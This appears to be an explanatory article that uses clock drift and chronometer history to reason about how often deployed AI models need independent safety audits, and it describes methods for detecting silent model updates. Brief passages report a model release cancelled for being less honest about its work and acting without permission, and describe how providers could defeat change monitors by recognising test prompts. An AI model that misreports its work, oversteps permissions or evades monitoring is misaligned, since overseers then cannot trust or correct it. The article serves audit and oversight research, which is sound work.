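# How long can a deployed AI model go between independent audits?

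## What is drift between checks, in a clock and in a deployed model?

A clock that runs slightly fast or slow builds up error until someone corrects it against a better clock. A deployed AI model can also change after outside evaluators have tested it for safety, and their findings may then describe it less and less accurately. For clocks, simple arithmetic is enough to work out how long to wait between checks. Most of the vocabulary for discussing drift also comes from clocks.

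Suppose a wall clock gains ten seconds a day, and its owner sets it every Sunday at noon by the time signal on the radio. It is ten seconds fast by Monday noon, thirty by Wednesday noon, and seventy by the following Sunday, just before it is reset. The *error* is the difference between the clock's reading and the true time. The *rate* is how fast the error grows, here ten seconds a day. The radio signal is the *reference*, the independent standard against which the owner checks the clock, and the week between settings is the *interval*. Whether a week is too long depends on the *tolerance*, the largest error the owner will accept. With a tolerance of one minute, the clock reaches its limit at noon on Saturday, a day before the owner resets it.

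A single reading of a clock's error doesn't show its rate, which is how fast the error changes. Laird (2012), in *Clock Synchronization Terminology*, gives the example of a clock that gains two seconds a day and starts the day one second slow. Around midday it shows the right time. Someone who checked it then would find no error, but would be wrong to conclude that it keeps good time. Measuring the rate requires two readings some time apart, with no correction in between.

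Here, "drift" has its ordinary sense of any build-up of error between checks, as when two clocks drift apart because they run at different speeds. Clock engineers often use the word differently. In the internet standards that Laird explains, the error is the "offset", the difference in speed is the "skew", and "drift" is a slow change in the speed itself, so the three relate as position, speed and acceleration do. By that usage the wall clock has no drift, because it gains the same ten seconds every day.

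Stanford HAI's *What is Model Drift?* defines model drift as a loss of performance that occurs because real-world data have moved away from the data on which the model trained. The model itself has not changed. Timekeeping has a similar problem, because atomic clocks run more steadily than the Earth turns, and an occasional leap second keeps civil time in step with the day. In AI safety, drift tends to mean changes to the system. Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal explore the hypothesis that an AI system that starts out aligned, with the aims its developers intended, will generally drift into misalignment after enough successive modifications. Both are drift in the ordinary sense, since the system's behaviour ends up different from what it should be. An audit interval has to allow for both, but changes to the system are the closer parallel to a clock that runs fast.

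### What a deployed model consists of

Customers of an AI company use more than a model's weights, the very large set of numbers that training produces and from which software computes each answer. The company usually places a system prompt, a standing set of instructions, before the user's message. Filters, often smaller models called classifiers, screen requests and answers and block some of them. A routing program may decide which of several models handles a request. Tools let the model search the web, run code or look things up in a collection of documents. Serving software runs the weights on the company's machines, sometimes at reduced numerical precision to save money. Each of these parts can affect the answer a user gets, and together they make up the *served system*.

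*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts changes made after release by layer. The model layer includes new weights and the same weights run at a lower precision. The system layer includes system prompts, classifiers, routing, tools and the amount of computation per answer. The surface layer covers differences between a company's chatbot and its API, the interface through which other firms' software sends requests. Abraham and Bucknall point out that current governance rules apply mainly to the weights, although many changes happen elsewhere.

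OpenAI's *Changelog*, its public record of API changes, has examples from 2026. On 3 February OpenAI reported that it had reworked its serving software so that GPT-5.2 ran about 40 percent faster, with the same weights. On 13 March it fixed a bug in the component that prepares images for GPT-5.4 and told customers that some image tasks might improve. Both models kept their names. Abraham and Bucknall note that Microsoft's Azure service, by default, runs OpenAI's GPT-5 models with content filters that OpenAI's own API does not apply, so two customers who believe they use the same model may see different behaviour.

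The name that a customer's software sends with each request is the *identifier*. An *alias* is an identifier that the provider can move from one model to another. OpenAI routes requests for "gpt-5.6" to a model called GPT-5.6 Sol, and its alias "chat-latest" points to whichever model ChatGPT currently uses. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has offered "deepseek-chat" continuously since May 2024 while repeatedly replacing the model behind it. A *dated snapshot*, such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", is meant to refer to a single release. The date is only a convention, and the provider's commitment never to move the name is more important. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has dropped dates from its newer identifiers but still documents them as fixed. It also helps if customers can look up which model an alias currently points to, but only two of the nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall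 examined published a list showing this.

A snapshot is a better guarantee than an alias, but it is hard for an outsider to tell how much better. Zhang and Esposito (*Reliability of AI Agents*, 2026) studied an AI agent that conducts job interviews. The firm behind it requested its models by fixed version names, but they still had to allow for the possibility that the vendor updated what it served under those names. Abraham and Bucknall found no way, at any of the nine providers, for outsiders to confirm that the system answering a request is the one described in the published safety evaluation. The technical means exist. Replicate, a company that hosts other developers' models, labels each version with a hash, a string of characters computed from the contents, so the label changes if the contents do.

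In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) distinguishes two kinds of change that can happen behind a model's identifier. In "version drift", the identifier still denotes the same model, but the provider changes how it delivers that model, e.g. with new filters or default settings. In "product drift", the provider replaces or withdraws the model itself. Either can be a *silent update*, a change in behaviour that the provider does not publicly tie to a named version and a date. OpenAI's repair of 13 March was not silent in this sense, because the company announced it with a date and the model's name, though a customer who never reads changelogs would have noticed nothing.

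### What an audit measures

Facchini describes an audit as a measurement of a system's output against a normative standard by someone other than the system's maker. In Facchini's audit, models from five providers acted as a venture investor. Each read a start-up's pitch and decided whether to invest and how much. Within each study, the pitch stayed the same while the founder's name and university varied, so any consistent difference in the amount offered had to come from those details. The result is a number, such as how much more money founders from elite universities receive.

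A safety audit, the kind at issue here, covers more ground but produces the same sort of numbers. Suppose an auditor sends a served system 2,000 requests for dangerous help and the system complies with 40 of them. The measured failure rate is 2 percent, but because the requests are only a sample, the true rate could easily be 0.6 percentage points higher or lower. A careful audit report gives the number with its margin, the standard, the tests, the identifier and the date. The newsletter article *Version Drift* argues that the record should also include the system prompt, settings, tools and scoring method, because the audit tests a configuration and the model's name identifies only part of it.

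An audit result describes the system on the day of the test. Facchini uses "temporal validity" for the period during which the result still accurately describes what the model identifier returns. This is a property of the result rather than the model, so a model can still work well long after a report about it has gone out of date.

### The comparison, item by item

The proposal is to treat a served system as a clock and the audit as its time signal. The table's figures for the served system are invented for illustration.

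| Clock | Served system |
|---|---|
| The clock | The served system behind one identifier |
| The time it shows | A measured failure rate, e.g. the share of dangerous requests with which the system complies |
| True time | The failure rate at which the auditor passed the system, e.g. 2 percent |
| The time signal | An independent audit |
| Error, in seconds | The present failure rate minus the accepted one, in percentage points |
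| Rate, e.g. ten seconds a day | Growth of that difference, e.g. a quarter of a point a month |
| Tolerance, e.g. one minute | The largest acceptable difference, e.g. one point |
| Time between two settings | The *re-evaluation interval*, from one audit to the next |
| Setting the clock | Correcting the model, e.g. by further training, a new filter or a return to an earlier snapshot |

A clock can drift in either direction, and so can a model's failure rate, which may fall after an update. Only a rise makes the model less safe, but a fall also makes the published figure wrong, which matters to anyone using it to compare two products. A clock's owner both reads the time signal and moves the hands, whereas with a model the auditor takes the measurement and the developer makes the correction, if anyone does.

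### Five assumptions behind the clock calculation

For a clock, the longest safe interval between checks is the tolerance divided by the drift rate. This holds only under certain conditions, which are so ordinary for clocks that people rarely state them.

The error has to be one measurable quantity. For a clock, this is the number of seconds it is fast or slow, which is all its owner cares about. The rate has to be steady, so that if the clock drifted ten seconds a day last month, the owner can expect the same next month. The owner must also know how much error is tolerable, which depends on what the clock is used for. A commuter can tolerate an error of a minute, while some mobile-phone base stations need to stay within a millionth of a second.

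The fourth condition is that the reference must be stable and independent. A time signal that drifted would pass its error on to every clock set by it. A signal that took its time from the clock under test would always agree with that clock, so comparing them could not reveal an error. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes the second point formally for AI systems. Suppose that two runs of a system leave identical internal records, but the system departed from its goal in only one of them. A monitor that reads only the record must give the same verdict on both runs, so it is wrong about one, and adding more monitors that read the same record does not help. The paper's example is a bibliography entry, which looks the same whether or not the cited work exists. Only a search of the literature can show whether it does.

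Finally, the check must not alter what it checks. Listening to the radio does not affect how the clock runs. The owner may then move the hands, but that is a separate act with a known effect.

### How far the comparison exists in print

A search found no publication that works out the comparison between a clock and a served model, so the table and the list of assumptions above are new and not backed by an established method. Some publications cover parts of the idea. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue of assessment criteria, requires that the interval between assessments relate to the expected speed of relevant change, but it gives no formula. In its example, a yearly check of a system that detects road users might establish whether the system recognises new kinds of road user, such as e-scooter riders. *Version Drift* describes an "evaluation half-life"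 that is longer for a pinned snapshot in a controlled workflow and shorter for a moving alias with live search, but it gives no number. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses the practice of instrument-makers as well as their language. One part of its method compares two samples from the same model, where any apparent difference must be noise. This helps detect a change but does not establish how often to check for one.

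Three papers derive a spacing between checks. Li and colleagues calculate how many steps an AI agent may take within a single task before someone checks its work. If each step is correct with probability at least *p*, given that all earlier steps were correct, then *L* steps in a row are all correct with probability at least *p* to the power *L*. The longest permissible stretch is the largest *L* that keeps this figure above a chosen target. With *p* at 95 percent and a target of 50 percent, it is 13 steps. This spacing is measured in steps rather than days, and the formula does not account for changes a provider makes to the model between tasks.

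Zhang and Esposito come closer by deriving the cheapest interval between evaluations of a deployed agent from the cost of an evaluation, the loss from errors and how fast the agent's reliability changes. They start from the control chart, a tool of factory quality control, and treat the change in reliability as random, whereas the simple clock gains time at a steady rate. The firm also runs the evaluations itself rather than leaving them to an outsider.

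The closest calculation to the one for clocks is in Wang (2026), *The Verification Tax*. It concerns calibration error, the gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right. Wang divides the tolerance for this error by the rate at which it drifts and calls the result the "verification half-life", though it does not measure the time for anything to halve. For medical AI, with a drift of 0.01 a month and a tolerance of 0.02, it is two months; for financial trading, with a drift of 0.1 a week and a tolerance of 0.01, it is about 17 hours. Wang assumed these drift rates rather than measuring them. Wang also concludes that a verification "becomes invalid" once the time is up, but this does not follow from the premise, which is only that the error drifts no faster than the stated rate. The premise guarantees that the audit result holds until then, though a model that drifted more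 slowly, or not at all, would still match its audit long afterwards.

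## How is the interval worked out for a clock with a steady error?

Wang's division of tolerance by drift rate is the rule for clocks with one term left out. A clock is seldom exactly right even just after its owner has set it, and the remaining error uses up part of the tolerance before any drift begins. If *e*₀ is the error left at the last check and *r* is the rate, the error after *t* days is

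*e*(*t*) = *e*₀ + *r* × *t*

Levine, in *Measuring Time and Comparing Clocks*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the same equation for a clock whose speed is wrong by a constant fraction. The next check falls due when the error reaches the tolerance *E*, so the longest safe interval is

*T* = (*E* − *e*₀) / |*r*|

Here *e*₀ is positive if it is in the same direction as the drift and negative if it is in the opposite direction, and |*r*| is the size of the rate regardless of direction. With a tolerance of one minute, the wall clock that gains ten seconds a day can run for six days if its owner sets it exactly, or five and a half if the owner sets it five seconds fast. An error in the opposite direction lengthens the interval. If the owner sets the clock a full minute slow, it shows the right time on the sixth day and is a minute fast on the twelfth,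 so it stays within tolerance twice as long as a clock set exactly.

### The longitude prize

The same equation gives the largest permissible rate when something else fixes the interval. For eighteenth-century navigators, the interval was the length of the voyage. The Earth turns 15 degrees an hour, so a navigator who knows the time at the home port and finds the local time from the sun can work out longitude from the difference, at one degree for every four minutes. A clock could keep the home port's time, but the crew had no good way to check it out of sight of land.

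The British Longitude Act of 1714 offered £20,000 for a method of finding longitude to within half a degree, which is two minutes of time. On a six-week voyage, that allows a clock an error of about 2.9 seconds a day (120 seconds divided by 42 days). The clockmaker John Harrison aimed for three seconds a day, according to Royal Museums Greenwich. A longer voyage requires a more accurate clock, and Harrison's watch took 81 days to travel from Portsmouth to Jamaica in its first official trial, so the two-minute limit allowed an error of only 1.5 seconds a day.

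That watch, now known as H4, sailed in November 1761 in the care of Harrison's son William. *The Marine Chronometer* (Gould, 1923) describes an early success. On the ninth day out of sight of land, the ship's officers estimated their longitude from speed and course as 13°50′ west, while the watch gave 15°19′. The captain offered to bet five to one that the watch was wrong. William predicted that they would see Madeira the next day if the chart was right, and in the morning they sighted one of the Madeira islands.

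Histories usually report that the watch H4 was 5.1 seconds slow at Jamaica, but the magazine Ocean Navigator disputes this figure. The watch was more than three minutes slow, which is outside the limit for the prize. The 5.1-second figure comes from subtracting a loss of 2.66 seconds a day for 81 days, a rate the Harrisons had not declared before the voyage. The rate first appeared a year after the trial, in an anonymous pamphlet probably written by a supporter, James Short. Short's longitude for Jamaica was also slightly wrong, and with the modern value the error becomes 14.1 seconds.

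A longitude error of nine seconds matters little when the tolerance is two minutes. The rate is a more serious problem. It was calculated from the 24 seconds the watch lost between two sets of observations of the sun at Portsmouth, nine days apart. Applying that rate to an 81-day voyage multiplies any mistake in the measured loss by nine. If each set was wrong by one second, in opposite directions, the calculated error at Jamaica would be wrong by 18 seconds. H4 would still be well within the tolerance, but nobody had committed to the rate in advance, and almost any watch can look accurate if its supporters are allowed to choose the rate afterwards.

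The Board of Longitude, which judged claims to the prize, refused to certify the result. According to Gould, its two technical grounds were that the longitude of Jamaica was too uncertain and that the method of finding the rate at Portsmouth was untrustworthy. There was also an argument that the result could have been luck, because someone who took a gross of ordinary watches to the West Indies might find one that happened to show the right time on arrival, and would have had as good a claim under the Act.

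Before the second trial, to Barbados in 1764, William Harrison declared H4's rate to the Admiralty in writing. He expected it to gain three seconds a day at 42°F, two at 52°F and one at 62°F, to keep exact time at 72°F, and to lose a second a day at 82°F. He would abide by an average gain of one second a day for the whole voyage. Astronomers found the longitude of Barbados from the eclipses of Jupiter's moons, and against that longitude H4 was off by 38.4 seconds after seven weeks, less than a third of what the Act allowed. When Harrison compared H4 with the Portsmouth clock again, 156 days after the first comparison, it had gained 54 seconds beyond the declared second a day. After temperature corrections as well, it had lost 15 seconds, less than a tenth of a second a day. The Board agreed unanimously that H4 had kept time well within the limit.

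### Why a known rate does no harm

H4 could lose more than three minutes on the way to Jamaica and still be a good timekeeper, because a navigator who knows a clock's rate can subtract it. Only departures from the expected rate then cause errors in longitude. As Levine points out, a constant difference in speed, however large, does not make a clock's future readings any harder to predict. Gould applies the same standard to the results of chronometer trials: "The best chronometer is that which changes its rate least and slowest." For a corrected clock, the interval is therefore

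*T* = (*E* − *e*₀) / |*r* − *r*′|

where *r*′ is the rate that the user subtracts.

*Clock Quality*, part of a guide to the software that sets computers' clocks over the internet, describes a computer clock that gained about 50 milliseconds an hour when left to itself. After correction for that rate, its error was only a few milliseconds over a few hours. American rules require the time stamps on financial transactions to be within 50 milliseconds of official time (Levine, 2020, *The Statistics of Computer Clocks and the Design of Synchronization Algorithms*). The uncorrected clock would exceed that limit in about an hour. If the corrected clock drifted by one millisecond an hour, it would take about two days to reach the limit. But the remaining drift is not steady. A typical quartz crystal changes speed by about one part in a million for each degree Celsius, so if the room warms by one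 degree, the clock's rate changes by 3.6 milliseconds an hour.

The rate that the user subtracts can also be out of date. Nevil Maskelyne, the Astronomer Royal, began testing chronometers at Greenwich in 1766. He measured each one's rate during its first month and judged it by that rate for the rest of the trial. The longer a trial lasted, the worse a chronometer tended to look, even if it had become steadier. The chronometer-maker Thomas Earnshaw eventually persuaded the Board of Longitude to judge each six months by the rate in the month just before. Maskelyne warned that an error of one second a day in the rate grows to three minutes in six months. He rejected a proposal to use the average rate over a whole year, because nobody on a voyage would know it until the ship was home. The same objection applies to the 5.1 seconds at Jamaica.

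Correcting for a known rate of error works only partly for AI models. Suppose a deployed system's failure rate is known to rise by a quarter of a percentage point a month. After two months, anyone can update the audit's figure from 2 percent to 2.5 percent without a new test. The published figure stays accurate, but the system complies with more dangerous requests than it did when it passed the audit. A navigator needs only the right time, and can work it out from a clock whose error is known. Users and the public need the system itself to be safe, so the whole rise counts against the tolerance, however well it was predicted.

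### When the rate itself changes

A clock's rate can also change slowly and steadily. If the rate increases by *a* every day, the error has a third term:

*e*(*t*) = *e*₀ + *r* × *t* + ½ × *a* × *t*²

Hewlett-Packard's engineering manual *Timekeeping and Frequency Calibration* gives the example of a rubidium clock, a kind of atomic clock, that has to stay within ten microseconds of the right time. Its speed increases by one part in a hundred billion every month. If an engineer sets both its time and its speed exactly right, the first two terms are zero, and the third reaches ten microseconds after about 26 days. The straight-line rule would have set no limit, because the rate was zero on the day of the check.

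Hewlett-Packard's method makes the interval almost three times as long for the same clock. The engineer sets the clock ten microseconds fast but makes it run slightly slow. Its speed gradually rises, and after 37.5 days it is ten microseconds slow and running at exactly the right speed. It then gains time until day 75, when it is ten microseconds fast again and the engineer has to reset it. The formula for this interval is 4 × √(*E*/*a*), so doubling the tolerance lengthens the interval by only 41 percent, whereas with a steady rate and an exact setting, the interval would double. According to the manual, the calculation assumes perfect conditions, and changes of temperature, vibration, shocks and instrument noise can all upset it.

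### How soon a check is worth making

All these calculations give the longest safe interval. Checking more often always helps if the reference is exact, but a time signal sent over a telephone line or the internet arrives with a delay that varies. If the variation is larger than the error the user's clock has built up since its last check, setting the clock by the signal makes it less accurate.

Levine turns this into a minimum interval. Suppose that readings of the reference scatter by a typical amount *M*, and that the user has already corrected the clock for its known rate. In Levine's model the remaining error is random and grows as *C* × √*t*, where *C* describes how unsteady the clock is. A single reading is worth using only once this error is at least as large as *M*, which happens when

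*t* ≥ (*M*/*C*)²

For example, if the signal scatters by 10 milliseconds and the clock typically wanders by 1 millisecond in the first hour, the user should wait at least 100 hours between checks. If the signal scatters by 20 milliseconds, the user should wait at least 400 hours. The user should therefore check less often when the signal scatters more, which Levine concedes may be surprising.

An alternative is to average many readings. The scatter of an average falls with the square root of the number of readings, so halving it takes four times as many. If each reading costs the same, the cost rises faster than the precision, and Levine advises taking the fewest readings that give the accuracy the user needs.

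Averaging does not always work. NIST used to set the clocks of its internet time servers over dial-up telephone lines, and chose how often to do so by comparing the stability of the signal received over the line with that of the server's own clock. As telephone companies moved calls onto packet-switched networks, the time at the servers was often wrong by 15 to 20 milliseconds. According to Levine, the errors tended to cluster around two values, so averaging did little to reduce them. NIST stopped using the telephone and gave each site its own atomic clocks.

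The same argument applies to a steady error. A clock with rate *r* takes *M*/|*r*| to build up an error as large as the reference's scatter, *M*, and checking it sooner is of little use. The scatter also shortens the longest safe interval, because a check may leave an error of *M*, and the clock then has only (*E* − *M*)/|*r*| before its error reaches the tolerance, *E*. If the reference is so imprecise that *M* is more than half of *E*, the minimum interval is longer than the maximum, and no interval satisfies both conditions.

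An audit of a served system can easily fall on the wrong side of this limit. The audit of 2,000 requests described earlier measured a failure rate of 2 percent, give or take 0.6 percentage points. If the tolerance is one point and the failure rate rises by a quarter of a point a month, the next audit is due after 1.6 months at most. But the rise takes 2.4 months to exceed the audit's margin of error, so an audit on the due date could not reliably distinguish it from chance. A larger audit would solve this, but more frequent audits of the same size would not. An audit of 8,000 requests would have a margin of about 0.3 points, and any interval between 1.2 and 2.8 months would meet both conditions.

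### Sudden changes of rate

From 1840 to 1914, the Royal Observatory at Greenwich ranked chronometers for the navy by a single score, with the lowest ranked best. George Airy, the Astronomer Royal, took the difference between a chronometer's largest and smallest weekly gain in a 29-week trial and added twice the largest change from one week to the next. A chronometer that gained eight seconds every day would have scored zero, the best possible score. If the weekly gain rose from zero to five seconds in steps of one second, the score would be 7, while a single jump from zero to five would score 15.

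William Ellis, Airy's assistant, explained the method in the *Horological Journal* in 1866. *The Marine Chronometer After Harrison*, a history written for collectors, quotes his opinion that a sudden change is "evidently the worst" of the two evils. The book's reason is that a navigator can notice and allow for a gradual change but not a jump. Airy's own explanation, which Gould reprints, is instead that week-to-week changes matter most on short voyages and slow changes on long ones, and that the double weight suited the general service of the navy, though perhaps not every other use. On Airy's account, the right penalty for a jump depends on how long the clock must go unchecked. The straight-line rule also fails when the rate jumps, because it needs a steady rate.

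Gould applied Airy's formula to earlier tests at Greenwich. H4, which did badly there in 1766 and 1767, scored about 124, while the best chronometer of 1882 scored 9.

### Chronometers that changed rate ashore

A rate measured in one place may not hold in another. In 1857 the English astronomer Hartnup described a chronometer that lost nine seconds a day more at 84°F than at 55°F. If a navigator measured its rate in a cool port and then sailed to the tropics, the error would exceed the two-minute tolerance within two weeks. New chronometers also tended to gain, but this often wore off by the second voyage.

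Moving a chronometer from land to ship could have a larger effect, as Fisher's *On the Errors in Longitude as Determined by Chronometers at Sea* reported to the Royal Society in 1820. Fisher had sailed towards the North Pole in 1818 with the ships *Dorothea* and *Trent*. Near Spitsbergen the chronometers were gaining on the rates measured in London, so the longitude they gave for one headland shifted by 20 minutes of arc in five weeks. In August the expedition landed nine chronometers at Fisher's observatory on an island, and the gain stopped. One chronometer, made by Baird, had been losing 3.4 seconds a day on board. It lost 18.2 seconds a day ashore and 6.5 seconds a day once it was back on board. A navigator who relied on the shore rate would have had the time wrong by two minutes in about eight days.

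Fisher ruled out the ships' motion as the cause, because the chronometers had gained even while both ships were stuck in ice. Temperature did not explain the gain either, because readings taken every two hours did not match the changes in rate. Fisher blamed the iron in the ships, which could magnetise the steel in a chronometer's balance wheel, and showed that magnets placed near watches usually made them gain. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because Fisher did not measure the magnetism that reached the chronometers on board. In the figures from other ships that Fisher printed as an appendix, most chronometers also ran at a different rate at sea from the one measured beforehand. But some gained and others lost, so no single correction would have worked for all of them.

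Whatever the cause, Fisher advised navigators to measure a chronometer's rate on board and then keep it in the same place and position. The equivalent for a deployed system is to audit it through the interface its users have, with the same system prompt, filters and tools. A test of the bare model through the developer's API may miss a change that only chatbot users encounter.

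## How often does the model behind a fixed name change?

Outsiders can best estimate how often a served model changes by counting how often its output changes under the same name. Two monitoring studies report averages of 0.86 and about 2.4 changes a year. Most of the models in both studies are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them, and companies other than the developer often serve them. Closed models seem to change less often, but there is little evidence on them.

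### Tracking the probabilities of one token

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Before each one, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and some providers return the logarithms of the highest probabilities on request. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) used these log probabilities to monitor endpoints (an endpoint is one model as served by one provider). They sent the single letter "x", asked for one token in reply, and recorded the log probabilities returned.

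Identical requests do not return identical numbers. Providers process requests in batches, and the other requests in a batch slightly affect the arithmetic. Successive requests may also run on different chips. The test therefore compares averages. It takes *N* responses from each of two periods and averages each token's log probability within each period. If *a*ᵢ is the average for token *i* in the earlier period, *b*ᵢ the average in the later one, and *n* the number of different tokens, the test statistic is

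*S* = (1/*n*) × Σ |*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ|

Suppose only two tokens appear. If one moves from −0.5 to −0.7 and the other from −1.2 to −0.9, *S* is the average of 0.2 and 0.3, or 0.25.

The researchers use a permutation test to judge whether 0.25 is more than noise. They pool all 2*N* responses, then repeatedly shuffle them, split them into two groups of *N* and recalculate *S*. If the model has not changed, the labels "earlier" and "later" are arbitrary, and the real *S* should look like the shuffled ones. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give an *S* at least as large as the real one.

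Chauvin and colleagues first tested this on 290 altered copies of five small open-weight models. Some copies had received just one step of further training on one conversation. With ten responses per period, *S* was higher for an altered copy than for an unaltered one about 91 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Comparing scores on 100 algebra questions gave 88 percent. At OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices, an hourly check costs 14 cents a year with the letter "x" and $332 with the algebra questions.

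The researchers then monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. An hourly test at the usual 5 percent significance level would raise about one false alarm a day at each endpoint, and they had no way to check which alarms were true. They therefore replaced the p-value with a much stricter rule. They compared each run of 24 hourly responses with the previous 24, and flagged a change only if *S* was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

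Of the 189 endpoints, 29 had suspected changes, for a total of 37. Each endpoint contributed less than three months of data on average, but together they contributed 42.8 years, so the rate is 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint-year, or about one every 14 months per endpoint. The figures vary widely by provider.

| Provider | Changes a year | Suspected changes | Endpoint-years | Endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
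| Fireworks | 2.2 | 9 | 4.1 | 14 |
| Lambda | 1.9 | 6 | 3.2 | 18 |
| Azure | 1.3 | 2 | 1.6 | 4 |
| Crusoe | 1.0 | 1 | 1.1 | 4 |
| Nebius | 0.9 | 7 | 8.2 | 36 |
| Chutes | 0.8 | 11 | 13.0 | 71 |
| xAI | 0.4 | 1 | 2.8 | 14 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 0 | 6.9 | 19 |
| Hyperbolic | 0 | 0 | 1.8 | 8 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |

OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed no changes in 6.9 endpoint-years. At the average rate they would have shown about six, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. OpenAI's true rate could still be up to about 0.4 changes per endpoint per year, and perhaps higher, because all 19 endpoints depended on one company's decisions over the same few months. DeepSeek also showed no changes, but this is almost no evidence about its rate because the data cover only one endpoint for about five weeks.

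According to Chauvin and colleagues, 34 of the 37 changes affected open-weight models. Providers other than Azure, xAI and OpenAI also had 34 changes in total. If Azure, xAI and OpenAI served only closed models, closed models changed three times in 11.3 endpoint-years, or 0.27 times a year per endpoint, compared with 1.1 for open-weight models. Three changes are very few to base a rate on, but 0.27 is a better starting point for an auditor of closed models than the overall rate of 0.86.

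The researchers asked some providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said that it makes changes regularly.

### Prompts on which two tokens tie

Only 23 percent of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to several hundred models, returned log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents a test for model changes that needs only the text of the reply.

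The method relies on a setting called temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses among likely tokens. At temperature zero, the model should always choose the likeliest. For most prompts, one token is well ahead, so the reply is the same every time and a small change to the weights doesn't affect it. For a few prompts, two tokens are almost exactly tied, and the reply alternates because rounding and batch effects decide between them. Even a tiny change to the weights can then put one token clearly ahead, which stops the alternation. The paper proves that, as the temperature falls towards zero, the signal from a small change, relative to the noise, vanishes if one token leads but grows without limit for almost every possible change if two or more tie.

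Such prompts are easy to find. The researchers sent random one-token prompts three times each and kept those that got differing replies. They found at least one such prompt at 78 percent of 131 endpoints.

For the monitoring, they used an earlier set of 53 endpoints, with up to five tied prompts for each. They sampled every prompt 50 times at the start and three times a day for the next 23 days. Each day they calculated the total variation distance between the new replies and the original ones, which is 0 if the distributions match and 1 if they have no reply in common. When an even tie collapses to a single token, the distance is 0.5. The researchers counted a change if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four days. Hourly checks with this method would cost about 52 cents per endpoint per year.

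Eight of the 53 endpoints changed in 23 days, a rate of 2.4 changes per endpoint per year. But the rule could not detect a change in the first or last four days, so changes were detectable for only about 15 days, which raises the rate to 3.7. Because this estimate rests on only eight changes, the true rate could also be anywhere from about half to twice as high.

The public changelog of Together AI, a model host, confirms one of the eight changes. On 29 January 2026, the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model. Two more changes, at Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud, affected DeepSeek-V3-0324, which Together AI had redirected to a newer version on 23 January. Chauvin and colleagues suspect that these two hosts made a similar swap.

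### What the counts leave out

The 37 changes were all large and sudden because the rule could detect only changes of that kind. An *S* of 1.0 means that a typical token's probability has changed by a factor of about 2.7 from one day to the next. If each log probability instead moved by 0.1 a day in the same direction, *S* would stay near 0.1 and never trigger an alarm, yet after a month the probabilities would have changed by a factor of 20. The fact that the rule found no slow drift is therefore not evidence that models don't drift slowly.

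The tied-prompt method does better here because it compares each day's replies with the original sample. But a tie breaks at the slightest change and then stays broken, so the method cannot distinguish a slow drift from a jump, or a small change from a large one. Another 2026 method, *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, sends every endpoint the same fixed prompts and accumulates evidence over time, which should also help detect changes too small to show in a single day.

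Neither count measures safety. One flagged change at the host Chutes altered the text of the tokens but not the probabilities, probably because of a superficial fix to the software that converts between text and tokens. It counts as one change, the same as when Together AI replaced a model with another twice its size. A new filter that blocks requests about weapons would not change the reply to the letter "x", so a monitor could miss the kind of change that a safety auditor most wants to know about.

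Updates can make a model less safe. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had improved in other respects but was less honest about what it had and had not done, and more likely to proceed without asking permission (Pearl, 2026, *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*). *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a change that did reach users. Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice through the same API name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

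The choice of endpoints also limits how widely the averages apply. The 53 endpoints in the tied-prompt study included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but most served open-weight models, at an average price of 38 cents per million input tokens. A host that competes on price has reasons to run a model at lower precision or move customers off old versions, and the developer of an expensive closed model may behave differently. Both studies also tested only APIs. Abraham and Bucknall found that none of the seven providers with both an API and a chatbot disclose which dated snapshot the chatbot uses, so API counts can't be used to infer what chatbot users get.

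Providers could thwart this kind of monitoring by recognising the test prompts and answering them consistently. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter. This ruled out one-token requests there, though OpenAI's own API still accepted them. Nothing suggests that OpenAI did this to evade monitoring.

### Names that move by design

Providers announce some changes, so no detector is needed to find them. DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) lists ten releases behind the alias "deepseek-chat" from 17 May 2024 to 1 December 2025, the same ten that Abraham and Bucknall count over nineteen months. The model changed every nine weeks on average, or nearly six times a year, which is about seven times the average rate among the 189 endpoints. The gaps between releases ranged from a week, in September 2025, to five months. DeepSeek moved the name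 to an eleventh model on 24 April 2026 and announced that it would retire the name on 24 July.

These changes were often substantial. The March 2025 release raised the model's score on AIME, a mathematics competition, from 39.6 to 59.4. DeepSeek's entries for the ten releases report many such scores but no safety results, so a customer could not learn from them whether the model still refused the same requests.

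DeepSeek has also changed the models behind the names that replaced "deepseek-chat". The name "deepseek-v4-flash", which looks like a fixed version, referred to a preview model in April 2026 and to a retrained one from 31 July. On 10 September DeepSeek retired that model too and temporarily routed the name to V4.1 Flash, which has a different architecture. The company told customers to use "deepseek-flash" instead, then switched that name to a newer model five weeks later.

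DeepSeek announced these updates with a version and a date, but customers still have little choice about them. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out that customers can test a new version of ordinary software and decide when to adopt it, whereas a hosted model can change while software that depends on it is running. Of the nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall examined, eight keep a public changelog, but only two explicitly flag changes that affect safety.

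### Altered prompts and serving faults

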